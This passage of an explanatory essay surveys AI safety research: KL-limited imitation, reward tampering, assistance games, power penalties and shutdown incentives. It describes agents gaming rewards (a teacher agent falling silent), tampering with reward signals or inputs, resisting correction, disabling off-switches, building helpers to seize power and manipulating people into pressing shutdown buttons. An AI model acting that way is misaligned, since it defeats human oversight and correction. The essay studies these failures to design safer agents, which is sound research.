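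A quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from its base distribution, which is about 2.3 nats for the top 10 per cent and 4.6 nats for the top 1 per cent. But a limit on the KL divergence does not cap the increase in any one action's probability. Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million choices. A policy that takes it once in a hundred, and is otherwise the same, makes the disaster 10,000 times as likely but has a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could make the disaster at most about 9 per cent more likely.

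In training, the usual method is to maximise the expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does this best. It gives an answer y a probability proportional to

b(y) · exp( R(y) / λ )

where R(y) is the answer's reward. With λ = 0.1, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the others. The penalty can therefore stop the agent from giving an answer that the base policy considers almost impossible, but not one that it considers merely very unusual.

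Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two policies' probabilities. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that when this distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the trusted people would never take them. Any finite limit on the KL divergence from those people would rule such actions out.

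### Why a Bayesian base policy gives way in new situations

Cohen and colleagues show that the KL limit is much less reassuring when the base policy is a model that predicts people, as it is in practice. One reason is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Training a predictor to give a high probability to whatever people do makes KL(people‖predictor) small, but safety requires KL(agent‖people) to be small. Suppose people never do X, while the predictor and the agent both do X with a probability of 0.005. Then KL(people‖predictor) is about 0.005 nats and KL(agent‖predictor) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

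*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how to learn a policy with a small reverse KL divergence from its teacher, which is the direction of divergence that matters for safety. It compares learners that see the teacher's probabilities with learners that see only the teacher's actions, which are all that human demonstrations provide. Its analysis assumes that trajectories with a very large divergence contribute little to the average, so it does not cover the rare, extreme departures that matter most for safety.

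Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior, with every computable policy on its list. Let E be an unprecedented event that has just happened, and let U be the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards. For any value v below the best achievable one, there is a policy with a value above v whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is less than

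d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) bits

A bit is about 0.69 nats. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that specifies x, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. None of these terms depends on how safely the trusted people behaved.

The proof adds a few lines to each program on the imitator's list, so that it behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and then finds and follows a policy with a value above v. If the added lines take Δ bits, the altered program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs in which the person now starts to maximise U. An agent that does the same diverges from the imitator by at most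 Δ bits, however long it continues.

The evidence doesn't rule out the altered programs, and for the same reason it doesn't rule out the warning models that protect the pessimistic agent. The warning models make that agent more cautious, but an agent with a KL budget can exploit the altered programs, because they make reward-maximising behaviour look like something a person might do.

If Δ is 60 bits, the policy's total KL divergence is about 42 nats, or 0.00004 nats per action over a million actions. Imitating people adds nothing to this total, so the agent can also imitate them until a suitable event occurs and save all of its allowed divergence for afterwards. If the agent can get a very high reward only by taking control of the reward signal, a KL limit must be tighter than these figures to prevent it from doing so.

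K(v · ξ) is the hardest of the three program lengths to interpret. It may be only tens of bits even for a long history, whose tiny probability could take a very long program to specify exactly. This is because v can be any number below the best value, so we can choose it to make the product simple. A few binary digits and an exponent are enough to get within 1 per cent of a target.

More training data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the amount of data only in that simple events stop being unprecedented once they happen. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that did so in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular step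 number is one such event. A typical number near a trillion takes about 40 bits to specify, but 10¹² takes far fewer, and there is always another round number ahead. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, because new road conditions keep appearing even after they collect enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy fits within the budget, but not that a given training method would find it. It also assumes an ideal predictor that no computer can run. A neural network might rule out some of the strange possibilities that Solomonoff's method allows, but Cohen and colleagues expect more careful and open-minded predictors to be more vulnerable.

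### The teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether a real predictor has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model that had been close to the state of the art, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a second program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, the short fragments of text that a language model produces.

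The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

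With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many more rewards fit into an episode. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats it could not stay silent throughout, but it used almost its whole budget trying. In both cases, the agent used most of these nats in the first few replies. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very few.

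The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

They also doubled the length of the episodes while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per token is therefore not evidence that an agent behaves like its base policy, and they advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

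A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. They estimated that frequency rather than measuring it, and internet text may contain a fair number of broken or empty transcripts.

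The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little KL divergence, push a predictor into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple, because silence only happened to be both simple and well rewarded here. The agent did not wait for an unprecedented event or do anything dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the predictor and the training were too weak to show the full failure. They think their argument helps explain an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that, when models were trained on an imperfect reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

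### A base policy that leaves out doubtful actions

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the one that asks for help. Let m(a) be the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to action a, and let p(a) be the probability that the trusted people would really take it. If the true model of those people is in the plausible set, m(a) is never larger than p(a). For any policy π, the ratio π(a)/m(a) is then at least as large as π(a)/p(a), and so

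KL(π‖m) ≥ KL(π‖p)

A policy that stays within its budget relative to m therefore also stays within that budget relative to the people. The altered programs from the earlier proof may still be plausible, but they can no longer help the agent, because m also depends on the true model. If people would never take an action, m gives it a probability of zero, and no finite budget allows the agent to take it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

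The protection is firm only against things that people would never do. An agent can still make a one-in-a-million action 10,000 times as likely with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from its base policy, as it could if the base policy were the people themselves.

The repair can also leave the agent with no permitted action. In the reactor example with α = 0.1, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, so any policy that always acts has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, on that step. A budget of 10 nats would run out after about 45 such steps. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and ask a person. The theorem about the cubes is some reason to hope that the imitator's need for help will fade, but it does not bound how often a reward-seeking agent would need help after leading the conversation or the reactor into an unfamiliar state.

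Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. If the list included only programs that run quickly, a computer could in principle calculate the imitator's probabilities, but it would have to weigh an enormous number of programs. Standard training produces a single network that approximates the average prediction, but the repair requires the lowest plausible one. An ensemble of networks might come closer, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. They expect a successful version to be "decently-superhuman" at best, because staying close to what people do rules out some of the best plans.

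### Related methods and current training

Developers can also add caution to the reward. Language models' answers are commonly improved by sampling N of them and keeping the one with the highest estimated reward. This makes no answer more than N times as likely, so it resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be one whose reward was overestimated. *Whether or Where?* (2026) relates the eventual quality of the chosen answers to how often the estimate is wrong by a very large amount, and proposes using separate data to decide when to cap N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward, which is meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Both methods discourage unfamiliar answers, but neither has the repair's guarantee about what people would never do.

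Safety researchers disagree about whether such restraint is worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an agent optimise less strongly would restrict its planning everywhere, even where planning is harmless, and that the added safety is unlikely to justify this restriction. The objection applies most directly to quantilizers. A KL budget is more flexible because it lets an agent depart from human behaviour where doing so brings the most reward, but the silent teacher used that flexibility.

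In 2024, Cohen and colleagues stated that all leading language models had been trained with a KL limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* still treated the KL-penalised objective as standard in 2026. This is evidence of what researchers use as a reference point, but it doesn't establish how strong a penalty the leading developers now apply, or whether they all still apply one. Dropping the penalty would not avoid the problem the theorem describes, because the agent could then adopt the same high-reward policies without being penalised.

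## Can the goal be set up so that seizing control does not pay?

Short horizons, pessimism and closeness to human behaviour all restrict how an agent pursues its goal. Another approach lets the agent optimise as hard as it can but changes the goal so that the agent gains nothing by seizing control. Researchers have tried changing how the agent uses its reward, making the agent uncertain about a goal that people hold, and penalising it for gaining power.

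### Two places to tamper

In many reinforcement-learning systems, a program called the reward function turns information about the world into reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with this program and tampering with its input. An agent could tamper with the reward function by installing a false software update that always returns the maximum reward. Holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera would tamper with the input, as would a self-driving car exploiting a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

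To find out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper, they draw causal influence diagrams. These have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else that matters. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it makes a decision. An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. An ordinary agent that can alter its reward function has two kinds of path:

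action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, but it could also earn reward by changing the reward function. The diagrams can rule out an incentive to do this but cannot prove that one exists, because a path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state would have no reason to change it.

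### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, she corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent uses the switches to make both rewarding and collects everything.

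A remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Write Rₖ for the reward function at step k and sₜ for the state of the world at step t. An ordinary agent at step k maximises the expected value of

Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

while Schmidhuber's agent maximises the expected value of

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

The agent no longer gains by stepping on the switches, because it scores plans with its current reward function, and switching to a more generous one later does not raise that score. Everitt and colleagues call this approach current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

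The agent may still have a reason to avoid correction. Suppose it could deliver three rocks by a path that passes the user, or two by a detour. If it passes her, she will correct it to work for diamonds instead, and it will deliver no rocks. An agent that foresees this compares two rocks with none and takes the detour. This is Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their present goals.

Everitt and colleagues propose having the agent plan as if it would always keep its present reward function, even though it won't. The agent then compares three rocks with two, walks past the user and gets corrected. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, already ignores future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, another standard algorithm, take them into account.

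The result requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. If people could read the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The agent also cares only about its present objective, so it might destroy all the diamonds while collecting rocks, before anyone corrects its objective.

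In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a world-model. If the designers have given the agent its reward function, it does not need to predict that function as a part of the world that might change. He thinks the real problem is tampering with the input, which judging plans by today's reward function does not solve.

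### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function would do the same, because that function counts fake diamonds as diamonds.

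In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested avoiding this with what he called a model-based utility function, which calculates reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, not directly from its observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens knows it did so and might believe there is only a 1 per cent chance that the goal area contains a diamond. A reward function that counts visible diamonds would give it 1, but one that counts the expected number of real diamonds would give it 0.01. Ring and Orseau's delusion box would be equally useless to an agent with the second reward function, because it would know that its observations were fake.

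The agent's beliefs come from its predictive model, which could change through training or interference. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to alter this model when it plans as if it will always keep its current one. They conclude that Hibbard's method then removes the incentive to tamper with the input, provided the reward function can determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done.

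That condition may be hard to meet. The beliefs might be the internal state of a neural network, in which nobody has identified the part that represents diamonds. If the reward function wrongly assigns high reward to some internal states, the agent has an incentive to enter them. Training a model to predict observations also does little to make it represent facts that no future observation could reveal.

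Cohen considers the method unworkable in general because the designers would have to write a perfect world-model by hand. Everitt and colleagues' conditions are weaker, since they let the agent learn its own model. But someone still has to specify which of its learned beliefs describe a good outcome. If people teach this by labelling examples, the labels are another physical signal, with the same ambiguity as the camera's readings.

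### Learning a goal that the agent cannot influence

In Everitt and colleagues' other remedy for tampering with the reward function, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence of what she wants. They want this learning to be uninfluenceable, meaning the agent's actions cannot change which goal it should expect to infer.

Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure that the user wants diamonds. If it asks her, it has a 70 per cent chance of becoming sure of diamonds and a 30 per cent chance of becoming sure of rocks, so its expected confidence in diamonds is still 70 per cent. If it pressures her into saying "rocks", it knows that her answer is not evidence of what she wants, so it stays at 70 per cent. Either way, it cannot expect to move its estimate towards the easier goal.

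One way to achieve this is to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact about the user and learn about it by Bayes' rule. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. Another way is to have the agent predict which reward function it would have received if it had followed some harmless policy, and maximise that function. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how she makes corrections can predict that she would have asked for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

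Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the agent's only remaining incentive is to make the evidence more informative. This can still cause harm, because the agent might interrogate the user by force or ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

Cohen considers a related proposal in which people judge hypothetical histories. He imagines a labeller who reads a record of complicated actions followed by normal-looking observations. If the actions secretly started other agents that seized power and faked those observations, the labeller could not tell and would give the history a good score.

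The table shows which incentives remain under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions.

| Design | Rewriting the reward function | Avoiding correction | Faking the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Today's reward function, allowing for later changes | Removed | Possible | Possible |
| Today's reward function, ignoring later changes | Removed | Removed | Possible |
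| Goal learned without influence | Removed | Removed, but the agent may disregard a correction | Possible, unless the goal concerns the agent's beliefs |
| Today's reward function applied to beliefs, ignoring later changes | Removed | Removed | Removed, if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly |

### An assistant that does not know the goal

Direct learning does not specify how an agent should infer what someone wants. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act optimally or nearly so. For example, if someone makes coffee every morning, a robot can infer that they want coffee.

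*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in having a robot copy the reward function it infers from a person. First, the robot would want coffee itself, when it should get coffee for the person. Second, the quickest way to make a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach the task, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat.

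Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The parameter θ (theta) represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of the same reward, which depends on θ, so the person has a reason to teach the robot what θ is, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

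In one of their examples, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. If the person ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. The total value is 92 × 0.52, or 47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

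### Why an uncertain robot should defer

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to let the person guide it, because she knows more about the goal. Suppose a gardening robot is 90 per cent sure that its owner wants an old tree removed. Removing it is worth 10 to her if she does, and −40 if she treasures the tree. The expected value of cutting it down immediately is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the robot asks first and cuts the tree down only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

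The robot therefore asks whenever the loss from asking is less than 4. It also has a reason to stop if she shouts, because the shout is evidence that she treasures the tree. The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to shutdown.

This reason for deference weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that she wants the tree removed, asking is worth only 0.04, so it may not ask. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a robot with a badly chosen prior can be confident and wrong.

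Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone building B is equally likely to start with either. If its initial probability for A is b, then seeing the person put a block at the side raises this probability to at most

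2b / (1 + b)

For b = 0.3, this is about 0.46, so the robot still considers B more likely and adds a block on top, which completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes B. A person who wants A cannot stop the robot from completing B, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is for the robot to expect the person to choose informative actions. Someone who wants B can put a block on top, so a block at the side becomes a clear sign that the person wants A. They prove that in a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning on each side is enough to reach an optimal pair of strategies. But assistance games in general take far too much computation to solve while the robot is working. Other researchers have questioned whether a robot should assume that people are trying to teach it. Lazarski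 and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption makes the robot more responsive to what people do, even if it is inaccurate.

### Human actions are also a signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about reward also applies when a robot learns its goal from human actions. The robot observes these actions through cameras, microphones and keyboards, so it faces the same ambiguity as with the box and the camera. It might conclude that it should do whatever the recorded actions imply the person wants. It could then seize the keyboard and type what someone would type if they wanted something very easy to provide. Cohen's essay concludes that the kind of information the agent gets about its goal is not the central issue.

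The assistance game has a built-in answer to this objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's payoff as the person's actual reward, which depends on θ, and nothing the robot types can change θ. A robot that seized the keyboard would learn nothing from the keystrokes, because it would know they were its own. Everitt and colleagues classify the assistance game as a form of direct learning, so the robot can benefit from influencing the person's actions only by making them more informative.

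This answer depends on the robot having the right rule for what human actions reveal about θ. Everitt and colleagues explain that the designers must supply this rule, because the robot never observes θ and so cannot learn the rule from data. A common choice is to assume that people are more likely to take actions that serve their goals better. But this rule does not describe actions the robot has tampered with. If the robot drugged someone, it might still take their behaviour as a sincere sign of what they wanted.

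The disagreement is therefore largely about where the rule for interpreting human actions comes from. A robot that has to work out this rule for itself will face the ambiguity Cohen describes. If designers supply the rule, they need one that stays accurate in every situation a very capable robot might create, and the robot may disregard later attempts to correct a mistake in it. I think the assistance game improves on an ordinary reward signal because it at least makes the person's wishes the goal, but it does not remove the need to connect those wishes to physical evidence.

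A robot that assists several people faces further difficulties. People with different wishes may mislead it to get more of what they want, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper studies a game in which people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the total benefit. Anyone who misrepresents their preferences must accept a worse option during the demonstration, which may reduce the incentive to mislead the robot.

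### A penalty for gaining or losing power

Designers may never be sure that they have specified the right goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore try to stop an agent from doing anything that would make a later correction useless. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that change the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. The agent maximises an adjusted reward:

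R(s, a) − λ · (the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, with values of 4, 3 and 3 if it does nothing. The table shows three things it could do instead.

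| Action | Ordinary reward | Auxiliary values | Penalty before multiplying by λ | Adjusted reward, λ = 0.67 | Adjusted reward, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.8 | 4, 2.9, 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Take a shortcut that breaks a machine | 0.9 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Seize the factory's power supply | 1 | 8, 7, 9 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

If the robot considers only this step, it works carefully when λ is 0.67 and seizes the power supply when λ is 0.05. The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down could increase its auxiliary values by disabling its off-switch. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

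The auxiliary goals do not have to include the one the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others. Breaking a machine, for instance, hinders every goal that requires it.

### Tests in simulated worlds

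Turner and colleagues used five small grids to test the method. In each of them, the agent should avoid a different mistake:

- pushing a crate into a corner where it gets stuck
- bumping into a person
- disabling its off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone

The full method avoided all five mistakes. An ordinary agent made the first three, and every simplified version of the method failed at least one test.

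The vase example shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the agent compares the present with a world in which it never acted. In that world the vase would be broken by now, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt. To avoid this, the full method compares each action with doing nothing from the current moment on.

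A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch. In a simplified calculation with γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 before scaling. But the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1, because an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next. The full version avoids this error by using a perfect model of the grid to look nine steps ahead.

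Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger world based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed existing green patterns that its reward did not mention. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, without the penalty.

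| Task | Side effects compared with the ordinary agent | Reward compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more in two of the tasks where no new cells appeared at random. But it lowered the agent's reward, and in the task with random new cells the agent usually received no reward.

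### How the penalty can fail

The penalty's strength, λ, has to be set correctly. In the small grids, an agent with λ above 1 never entered the goal, because doing so ended the episode and removed every chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough λ stopped moving. The method also does not prevent serious mistakes while the agent is still learning.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. It also requires the agent to calculate the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal. Their version replaces these values with scores from a group of overseers and raises λ after each harmful outcome. This can limit the rate of repeated, observable harms, but would not help if the first failure were a successful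 takeover.

A long planning horizon also weakens the penalty. In the factory example with λ = 0.67, seizing the power supply lowers the robot's adjusted reward on that step by about 0.73, compared with working carefully. If the robot could then earn 1 per step without further penalties, it would make up the loss within four steps. Comparing the present with a world in which the robot had never acted would keep the penalty in place, but it would also bring back the incentive to return the vase to the conveyor belt.

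Cohen's main objection is that the penalty applies only to the agent's own abilities. An agent could build a helper that takes over the world and pursues the original goal while keeping the agent's own power unchanged. The agent would also have a reason to want a powerful helper to counteract occasional chance events that would alter its abilities.

Cohen's essay makes a similar objection to relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Keeping a safe state within reach is itself a goal, and control over the world would help the agent achieve it. The simulated worlds did not test the objection about helpers, because none let the agent build another agent.

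## Can an agent be built that does not resist being switched off?

A strong enough penalty for changes in an agent's power can discourage it from disabling its off-switch. Other researchers address shutdown directly by trying to design an agent that does its job competently until someone turns it off and has no reason to interfere with that decision. An agent that maximises reward will have such a reason if it expects more or less reward from shutdown than from carrying on.

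### What death is worth to AIXI

AIXI's mathematics implies a concept of death, although nobody programs one in. Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities that add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that the agent makes the same choices as it would if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing probability as ignorance.

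If designers don't specify a reward for death, it is implicitly 0. When all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, so an agent that knows its environment will never take an action that is certain to kill it immediately if it has an alternative worth more than 0. Now suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward they specified, so that a task with a reward of 0.6 per step now has a reward of −0.4. In standard theory this makes no difference, because it lowers the value of every policy equally, but here the reward for death stays at 0, so death is now better than the task. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent will kill itself as soon as it has an action that is certain to do so. Designers can avoid this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward.

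AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but each step it survives makes the environment seem safer. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. If the agent is still alive after 20 steps, the dangerous hypothesis has 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of the weight of the safe one. Only the agent's death would refute the safe hypothesis, and the agent can never observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually becomes sure it will survive what it is doing, however risky that is. It may still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

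They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent for which death was the best outcome would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) similarly propose an AI that would shut down rather than harm anyone if it worked out how to escape human control.

The main objection, from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), is that an agent that wants to be off but cannot reach its off-button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this less serious than it sounds, and note that an agent with access to the button will press it. That agent would be harmless but would do no work. The proposal therefore needs an agent that cannot reach the button until it becomes dangerous, and the objection still applies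 until then.

### What people want from an off-switch

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. At the least, it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or report them, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. To study this in miniature, they look for a utility function that gives an agent with a shutdown button

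- a reason to shut down when someone presses the button
- no reason to prevent a press
- no reason to cause one
- a reason to build other agents only if they obey the button too
- a reason to pursue its normal goal otherwise.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalising an agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button is not enough, and compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They argue that the agent would still gain by influencing its programmers, and would search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition missed.

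Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not work either. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 to it and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the button. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, and the agent would give up anything less than 3 to prevent a press. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 13, and the agent would give up anything less than 7 to guarantee a press. It has neither incentive only when shutdown is worth exactly 10. If the agent then wins a lottery that makes its future work worth 100, it again has a reason to prevent a press.

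### Compensation for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adjusts the payment so that the two cases always balance. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent takes an action a, someone either presses the button or does not, and the agent acts once more. Let N be its normal utility and S a utility function that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

N, if nobody presses the button

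S + f(a), if somebody does

where f(a) = E[ N | no press, a ] − E[ S | press, a ]

If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, the compensation f is 9. After the lottery win, it is 99. Whatever the agent does first, it expects the same utility with a press as without one, so it will not give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down, because f does not depend on what it does afterwards.

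The drawback is that until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues N and is certain that no press will ever come. It therefore places no value on being easy to stop. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the button would lower N by 0.01, and that machines which kept running after a press would lower S by 1,000. The agent leaves the feature out, because f would rise by 1,000 to cancel the loss. For the same reason, it would not use any resources to repair a broken button. It has no incentive to disable the button, but may well destroy it as a side effect if that speeds up its work.

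Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the machinery, according to Soares and colleagues, but the agent still acts as if it held false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

The agent can also gain by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button after tails. Then the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[ N | no press ] is 10, and the compensation raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that could not reach the button might commit to doing damage after every disappointment so that people would press it.

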